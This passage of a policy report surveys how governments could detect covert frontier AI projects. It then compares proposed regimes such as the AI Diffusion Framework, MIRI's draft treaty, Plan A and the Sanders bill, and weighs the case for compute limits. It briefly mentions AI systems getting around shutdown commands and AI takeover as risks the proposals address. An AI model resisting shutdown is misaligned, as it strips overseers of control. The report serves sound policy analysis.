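|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, and researchers who stop publishing | Colleagues, recruiters and conference organisers | Often a year or more before a large training run | An ordinary start-up, or a company's secrecy policy |
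| Fundraising and budget lines | Investors, banks and auditors | Before the project can pay for many chips | Cloud computing or other military research |
| Data licences and labelling contracts | Publishers, data vendors and their contractors | Months before training, and during it | Improving an existing chatbot |
| Heavy use of other firms' models | The companies that sell access | Mostly during post-training | A busy software company, or a reseller |
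| Power and construction | Utilities, builders and satellite operators | A year or more before the site opens | Cloud computing, cryptocurrency mining or a factory |

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow many of them. If 20 experienced pretraining engineers joined an obscure company, their former colleagues would notice. But an agency that watched only established researchers would miss new talent, as it might have missed much of DeepSeek's largely home-grown team.

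Mike Kuiken of the U.S.-China Commission, which advises Congress, said a state programme to build human-level AI would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). Spread over five years, that is about 1 to 2.5 per cent of China's official annual defence budget, so a government could hide the money among other programmes. A private company would find this harder. News of DeepSeek's attempt to raise $12 billion reached the press before the deal closed.

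Even armies leave public records of routine purchases. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's armed forces published over three years. They show the military acquiring advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American compute or distilled from American models. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining such open records, much as banks combine information to detect money laundering. It mentions a Ukrainian project that searches public procurement records to estimate the country's computing capacity. These methods should work well for ordinary government purchases, but states presumably keep their most secret contracts off public websites.

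**Data.** An order for training data reveals much about the buyer's plans, which is why Meta's rivals left the data supplier Scale AI after its deal with Meta. But a covert project could order through a front company or create its own training tasks.

**Other firms' models.** Anthropic could detect the distillation of Claude because it happened on the company's own service. An outside government would need the company's logs to check such a claim. The Chinese embassy dismissed a similar White House accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. A lack of detected distillation is also weak evidence that a developer isn't training on another firm's model, because the developer can download an open-weight model and train on its answers in private.

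### Combining weak signals

The strength of a signal depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears when an organisation has a covert frontier project than when it doesn't. If the signals are independent, Bayes' rule gives

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Suppose 1 in 100 of the organisations under watch has a covert project, which makes the odds 1 to 99. An analyst then finds unusual hiring, unexplained funding and large data purchases at one of them, with likelihood ratios of 5, 3 and 2. The odds become

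(1 ÷ 99) × 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 ÷ 99,

and the probability is 30 ÷ 129, or about 23 per cent.

This assumes that the signals are independent, which they often are not. A legitimate start-up that has just raised a lot of money will use it to hire people and buy data, so one ordinary event can produce all three signals. If only the strongest signal counts, the probability is 5 ÷ 104, or about 5 per cent.

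The effect on false alarms is easier to see with whole numbers. Take 1,000 organisations, of which ten have covert projects, and suppose the signals appear at these rates:

| Signal | Covert projects that show it | Innocent organisations that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual hiring | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Unexplained funding | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Large data purchases | 60% | 30% | 2 |

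If the signals are independent, about two of the ten covert projects will show all three, along with about six innocent organisations. About three-quarters of the alarms will then be false, and the agency will miss about eight projects. If it instead investigated everyone with unusual hiring, it would find five of the projects but also investigate 99 innocent organisations. If the signals always appeared together, waiting for all three would leave the same 104 suspects.

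American intelligence made this kind of mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim relied almost entirely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his account. Many reports repeated the claim, but they added almost no evidence because they came from the same source.

The starting probability matters just as much. If only 1 in 1,000 organisations had a covert project, the same three independent signals would raise the probability to just 3 per cent. Starting from 1 in 100, an analyst who wanted to be 90 per cent sure would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 900. Nobody has measured the ratios for any of these signals, so the calculation is more useful for deciding what evidence to look for than for estimating the true probability.

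### Satellites, power and chip records

Satellites and electricity meters can provide stronger evidence, at least for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how detection becomes harder as a site shrinks:

| Chips (in H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and some factories |
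| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-size commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for a fairly small building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so 3 per cent is still well over 100,000, and an analyst also has to consider the size and layout of the equipment. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten take their detection limit from this one small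 study and accept that intelligence agencies may do better.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A state could also keep a site off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

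The best time to detect a hidden data centre is often during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the most promising way to detect one on the seabed is to watch the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Once the site was running, its heat would be hard to detect except in very shallow or calm water. But according to the paper, building underwater would be a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives, because the builders would struggle to maintain the chips.

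A large building site can also attract suspicion without any sign of chips. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a huge military complex near the Chinese capital may hide a data centre for building human-level AI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that China would try to conceal such work. That is true, but evidence would also be absent if the site were only a command centre, so the lack of it doesn't support his theory.

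Chip records help most with estimating how much compute could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four days, though hiding so many together would be extremely difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who is trying to hide could keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips undetected.

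The location of chips that an organisation owns may also be unknown. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Tracking is a sound approach for new chips, but it does not find those that have already disappeared. Hiring and data purchases could help find them by suggesting which organisations to investigate.

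### Insiders and national intelligence

People who work on a project can provide much better evidence than its suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think chip security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the technical layers need more research before anyone can rely on them. Governments could start using the three non-technical layers quickly. The report treats satellite images and open sources only as supplements.

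Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 on Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini. If each insider independently has a probability *p* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each team member independently has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of exposing the project, a team of 287 has a 76 per cent chance of being exposed within a year. A team of 30, which might be enough if AI systems did most of the research, has only a 14 per cent chance.

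However, a state can choose loyal insiders and watch them, so they are not independent. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, began work in the early 1970s and employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its full scale only after one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Good whistleblower programmes can make reporting more likely. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues would give staff regular meetings in person with inspectors, so that an employer could not easily cut off contact. They would also let staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told the inspectors,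 because staff can't report a false declaration if they don't know what it said.

Interviews can expose people who are trying to hide something, because a group has to keep its story consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher would add polygraph tests and fund research into better lie detection, while Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detection because governments could abuse it. Current polygraphs also produce too many false alarms. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated that a test able to catch eight of the ten spies in a group of 10,000 employees would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people.

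National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit spies and trace payments for chips without the suspect's cooperation. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as customers looking for chips. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may refuse to reveal its sources, which makes its claims hard for other countries to check. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies improve how they collect and analyze intelligence on foreign AI development.

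AI projects give intelligence agencies less to find than nuclear projects do. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that anything similar will reveal a breakthrough in AI. It adds that some senior American officials at first refused to believe even the nuclear evidence.

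### How long a project could stay hidden

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the risk of secret projects, and how governments could detect them, among its open research questions. The most detailed estimate since then, of how much compute a state could hide, comes from the work behind AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that the United States monitors competently but finds no unambiguous evidence.

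The same shares of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. If they were all H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed, the smaller number could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over six months and the larger in two weeks. The scenario's team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain. It expects a covert project to progress slowly, because it would have far less compute than the open projects. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the scenario, put about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres that owners could declare, but the remaining 1 per cent could still be a lot of chips.

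None of these estimates covers how long a project would last before someone found it. Weapons programmes are only a rough comparison. Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor in about 2001, and Israeli and American intelligence identified it in 2007. An AI project may not need to stay hidden for nearly as long. If agencies had a 30 per cent chance of finding a project in any year, one that took three years would have a 34 per cent chance of escaping detection, while one that took six months would have an 84 per cent chance. As algorithms improve and the necessary cluster shrinks, a covert project could become shorter and harder to detect.

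### From suspicion to inspection

A 23 per cent probability is too low to justify sanctions, but it could justify an inspection. If the estimate were accurate, inspectors would find a covert project in nearly one in four visits. At 5 per cent they would need about 20 visits for each discovery, and every unnecessary visit would cost money and put an innocent company's secrets at risk. It would therefore make sense to ask about hiring and purchases first, and to visit only if the answers didn't explain the signals.

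The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a model. A member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government that wanted to obstruct it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation if a state refused to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That would discourage refusals, though a state might also refuse in order to protect an unrelated military secret.

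Hiring, funding and data purchases cannot prove a violation, because none of them shows that a forbidden training run took place. Inspectors would need evidence of the run itself, such as the chips' activity records, the training code or the model. They would also need to know where to look for it. A data vendor may know who paid for 10,000 training tasks but not where the customer keeps its chips, so inspectors would still need chip records, satellite images or an insider to find the right building.

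## Regimes that combine several levers

Several regimes proposed since January 2025 act on more than one input. They also try to settle what must be decided before inspectors can visit a suspect site: what is forbidden, who may order a visit and how to punish violators. The American government issued one, the AI Diffusion Framework, but withdrew it before anyone had to comply. The others are a draft treaty, a scenario and a bill.

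### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes its three parts: a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, a revised programme for approving data centres abroad, and new export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

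The chip rules sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 close allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, got a quota. Most countries in this middle group could import chips with a "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. This is the department's measure of computing speed, on which one H100 scores 15,824, so the quota came to

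790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

A buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the quota. A data-centre operator could go well beyond the quota by becoming a "validated end user", which required strict security standards and regular reporting.

Each part of the framework blocked a way around the others. Without the control on weights, a company could have trained a model in Virginia and sent the file to a country whose chip imports were capped. That country could also have bought enough chips to train its own model if there had been no quotas. Both controls would have failed if a spy could copy weights from an approved data centre or a smuggler could take its chips, so a data centre's approval depended on its security.

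The individual limits were fairly loose. A country that put its whole quota in one cluster could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 11 weeks. The quotas would therefore have limited how widely a country could use AI more than its ability to train one strong model. The weight controls covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

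Nvidia argued that the framework would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials replied that most orders were small enough to escape the quotas. The European Commission objected that 17 EU members were in the capped group. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the framework and told enforcement staff to ignore it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.

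The department said the framework would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That week President Trump was in the Gulf announcing AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had quotas under the framework. Nobody can know whether the framework's parts would have worked together. But the quotas depended on cooperation from the countries they limited, many of which were friendly to the United States and saw no reason to accept them.

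### The agreement proposed by MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, wants a halt that applies to everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would last until researchers knew how to build such a system safely, which could take decades. The draft sets these limits:

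| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned |
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| A training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| A cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

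The limits on chips and on training support each other. Under Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about chip performance, the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could run small experiments but would struggle to finish a banned run. The ban would also prohibit training at a scale developers already reach, since pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro used nearly ten times the limit.

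Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. They would have to update a register of their clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory. If inspectors could not verify what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch off the chips.

Compute limits alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² after

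ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years,

and 16 unmonitored chips could then produce it in about a week. At sixfold a year, this would take only 2.6 years. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. It restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites, but allows research on particular uses such as medical diagnosis.

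The rules on research and training also help enforce each other. Anyone planning a monitored training run would have to show inspectors the code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. A new method in the code would suggest that someone had done banned research. Inspectors would also interview former frontier researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

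The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto, and each would also use its own intelligence agencies to check compliance. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members. Violators would face sanctions first, and members could eventually take stronger action to disrupt a project.

The council could order up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need consensus, so either founding member could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An accuser could still use its own satellites and spies, and would probably treat a veto as a sign of guilt. Even so, the two founding members would have the most protection from inspection, and they are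 also the countries most able to cheat.

Scher and colleagues answer several objections to their plan. They respond to the charge that it would help authoritarian governments by arguing that, without it, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to come soon. They accept that political will is lacking and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty. They also considered destroying all AI chips, which would give other countries much more time to respond to a violator, but decided that the benefits of existing AI were worth keeping.

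Scher and colleagues give a good reason to act early. Once a finished model can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter. That judgement looks out of date now that Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to help with its research.

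The thresholds also allow more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would match one of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, which is more compute than OpenAI used for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds, but the United States and China could each veto the change.

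### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from July 2026, recommends a different deal between the United States and China. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while developers keep training stronger models. It limits algorithmic progress but lets compute grow, so most improvement comes from larger training runs. According to the *Additional research for Plan A* discussion, the team chose this approach because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects.

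The plan also makes nearly all AI research public. In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, companies would do all frontier research in data centres monitored by American and Chinese auditors. Anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on unfinished models and read the code. Separate data centres would run approved models for customers.

The weights would stay secret even from the researchers. To prevent theft, each research site could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything the site sent.

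The United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could destroy them. American ones might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. The plan calls this threat "mutually assured compute destruction".

Anthropic's compute disclosures in December 2026 made backslashN doubt that inspectors could watch every cluster that could use the published algorithms. Another participant concluded that the slowdown could not last as long as the plan assumes. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that new methods made training about three times as efficient in 2026. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with those methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

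Plan A already accounted for quite a large covert project. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert project run by the Chinese state, before factoring in detection. The plan relies on the open projects staying far ahead of such a project. The disclosures raise more concern about smaller groups, which could use published methods but might escape monitoring.

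The most detailed criticism concerns the growing stock of chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that world compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A's team estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, a process that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. Algorithms the two governments had banned would also be public and ready to use.

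The threat of destruction is meant to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that either government would carry it out. A government that attacked its rival's data centres would probably lose its own in return, and the plan also makes chip factories and robots targets. Leaders might hesitate for days, which could be too long. The plan would also raise China's share of world compute from about 8 per cent to 20 per cent by 2040 and cut the American share from 80 per cent to 35 per cent. That could leave China much better placed if a race resumed.

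Forethought would start by freezing hardware and allowing slow progress in algorithms. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be much harder. Plan A accepts that a version based on limiting compute might be easier to enforce and calls for someone to work it out in detail. But restricting chips would not stop better algorithms from leaking, the problem the original plan was meant to avoid.

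Others object to the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to the AI Futures Project, complains that the plan explains how governments would see each other's research but not how they would decide what to ban. One member of the AI Futures Project answered that the team had left this open on purpose, and that even a loosely organised deal would be a significant improvement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the necessary political change. He points out that the team itself gave the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

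Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate either Plan A or an agreement like MIRI's. Lifland adds that if China were determined to race, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that starts with the finished model. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

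The bill would first pause advanced AI development in the United States. A new cabinet-level agency would then write safety rules and set up a model review process, after which development below the banned level could resume. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

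The summary contains no compute threshold and no specific controls on data, research papers or hiring. The pause would affect all of these indirectly, because American companies could not use them to develop more advanced models. The threat of prison would also give researchers a personal reason to refuse illegal work. The summary mentions chips only in foreign policy, where the bill would support international agreements and tools such as export controls. Sanders had targeted compute more directly in March with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

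A ban based on capability addresses the danger itself, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore used compute limits, though they would have preferred capability limits. The bill's definition is also broad enough that prosecutors could argue it already covers some leading models. The pause would help with the prediction problem by stopping new projects before anyone had to test the resulting models. However, regulators would need a clear definition of "advanced" development to apply it, and a measurable one would probably bring compute or spending back into the law.

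Another objection is that China would keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The sponsors would respond by seeking agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere, but a domestic law can't guarantee them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill had when its sponsors announced it, and Congress has not passed it.

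### The regimes compared

| | Diffusion Framework | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Limits chip exports by country | Caps training and monitors clusters larger than 16 H100s | Lets compute grow under monitoring | Supports export controls but sets no cap |
| Research | No limits | Bans work that advances general AI | Publishes nearly all of it and slows new algorithms | Pauses advanced development |
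| Data | No limits | Inspectors review data for larger runs | Some datasets stay secret | No specific limits |
| People | No limits | Interviews, auditors and protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders can take part in frontier research | Up to 20 years in prison for violations |
| Trained models | Licences for exporting the most advanced closed weights | Existing models keep running, with limits on further training | Weights stay in secure data centres, and customers can use the models | Bans and destroys superintelligent systems |
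| First step | Chip licences and quotas | Declare clusters and move them to monitored sites | A monitored deal between the United States and China | Pause development |
| Enforcer | US Commerce Department | The United States and China, each with a veto | The United States and China, each able to destroy the other's data centres | A new US agency |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Withdrawn before companies had to comply | No government has adopted it | No government has adopted it | Congress has not passed it |

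### Restricting, hiding or publishing research

MIRI and the AI Futures Project agree that unlimited algorithmic progress would undermine a slowdown. MIRI would ban the research, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow some of it if everyone could see the results. A third approach is to let companies continue their research but keep the methods secret, as level 5 of RAND's security scheme is meant to do.

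Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary here. As algorithms steadily improved, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, until even ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, such as the Transformer, which by one estimate saved as much compute as two years of normal progress. A completely different kind of AI might need few chips from the start.

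The legal precedents for such a ban are uncertain. Since 1946, American law has treated information on designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this doctrine was constitutional. The ban could also block useful safety work. For example, inspectors might have blocked reinforcement learning from human feedback because it makes models more capable.

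*AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that publishing research would improve oversight, because officials would otherwise rely on advice from employees of the companies they were regulating. If research were public, academics and competitors could check a company's safety claims, and more people could work on making models safe. Companies would also have less reason to race for new algorithms, since competitors could copy them immediately.

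Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by an evaluator at METR, describes the current obstacles to auditing AI companies. For a report on risks at these companies, METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant. The companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything they had provided. One employee spent three weeks testing a company's safeguards from the inside but was not free to tell his own manager what he found. The evaluator supports full transparency but expects governments to settle for outside audits, because publishing everything would wipe out valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China.

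Plan A's team estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under each approach:

| Approach | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% |
| Keep research inside secure sites, but let staff come and go and publish edited reports | 47% |
| Keep staff on site and stop them from communicating with anyone outside | 14% |

These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Suppose open projects became 100 times as efficient, and the percentages applied to the logarithm of that gain. A covert project would become about 22 times as efficient under full publication, 9 times under partial secrecy and only twice under strict confinement:

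100^0.67 ≈ 22, 100^0.47 ≈ 9 and 100^0.14 ≈ 2.

If the estimates are roughly right, most of the benefit of secrecy comes from confining the researchers, and few companies or governments would accept that for years. Partial secrecy would deny outsiders much of the evidence they need and still let a covert project become nine times as efficient.

The choice between publishing algorithms and keeping them secret depends on whether covert projects or badly designed rules are the greater danger. Plan A treats bad rules as the greater danger and therefore favours publication. It also proposes slowing the discovery of new algorithms, because undiscovered methods cannot leak. Publication could discourage companies from looking for faults in their own models, since they could not hide embarrassing results. A government also could not take back a published algorithm if it learned that a small hidden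 cluster was enough to use it, whereas it could later loosen a research ban or publish a secret.

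## Testing whether a combination beats compute alone

MIRI's agreement and Plan A both add rules on research to rules on chips, and the additions are expensive in privacy, secrecy or lost advantage. To judge whether an addition is worth its cost, start with the main lever, usually compute, and work through four steps:

1. List the ways a developer could get round the main lever.
2. Match each added lever to the routes it would close. A lever that closes none may still be good policy, but it does not strengthen this regime.
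3. Look for a single event that would defeat both levers.
4. Count what the addition costs, including any damage to the levers already in place.

Baker and colleagues point out that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a sensible violator will look for it. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared data centre and a 20 per cent chance at an undeclared one. Raising the 90 to 99 would barely improve the chance of catching a careful violator, while raising the 20 to 40 would double it.

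A second check on the same route helps only if it can catch violations the first misses. If each catches 60 per cent of violations independently, together they catch 84 per cent. If both rely on logs the operator supplies, one forged log defeats both, and together they still catch only 60 per cent.

### How long a monitoring margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and inspectors can reliably notice any project that uses more than 10²⁴. A covert developer then needs methods 100 times as efficient as today's. The decay formula gives the time this takes:

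| Yearly efficiency gain available to the covert developer | Margin with a floor of 10²⁴ FLOP | Margin with a floor of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 10 years |

Slowing the spread of algorithms so that covert developers improve twofold a year instead of sixfold adds four years. Better monitoring, which lowers the floor tenfold, adds 1.3 years at the sixfold rate and 3.3 years at the twofold rate. Each measure adds more time when the other is in place, which is the best argument for combining them.

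The margin can also disappear suddenly. After five years of twofold annual gains, the covert developer would still need about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that requirement would take more than another year and a half to fall below the floor. A leaked method as valuable as the Chinchilla rule, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, would bring it below the floor immediately. Stolen weights would end the margin at any time, because the thief would not need to train anything.

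A government that relies on secrecy is vulnerable to leaks. If licensed laboratories keep improving sixfold a year while outsiders manage only twofold, then after three years the laboratories will be 216 times as efficient as they are today. A complete leak at that point would end a margin that officials expected to last another three and a half years. If the government also slowed research inside the laboratories, there would be less to steal.

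The floor is also uncertain. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, but it is a tenth of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can detect. They caution that they have not looked closely at active concealment. If the true floor is 10²⁵ FLOP, every margin calculated with a floor of 10²⁴ FLOP halves.

### The case for compute alone

To regulate compute, a regulator measures one quantity at a small number of companies, and nobody needs permission to publish a paper or change jobs. Compute use may also become easier to check. Most large training runs repeat the same step on all their chips at once, so a data centre's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated power readings to test a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the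 training, the program caught at least 96 per cent of training runs at sites that claimed only to be running finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

They also tried eight ways of hiding. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, hiding this way also raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 per cent. Metering power is unusually unintrusive because it doesn't reveal anyone's messages or code. But the meter has to be installed at a site the inspectors already know about, and power use may be harder to interpret in real data centres than in simulated ones.

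Compute rules are also harder to abuse than rules based on judgement, because a company either exceeded its compute limit or it didn't. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares compute limits with a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The risk-based system is better in principle, because it rewards a company for using safer methods. But an official could use it to punish a company he disliked, and nobody could prove that an assessor's estimate was biased.

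A stronger version of these rules would limit the compute a company spends on all research, not only on training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November, contains the most detailed plan. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. Companies would then cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. In one illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, so the company could earn more from the same chips.

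Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

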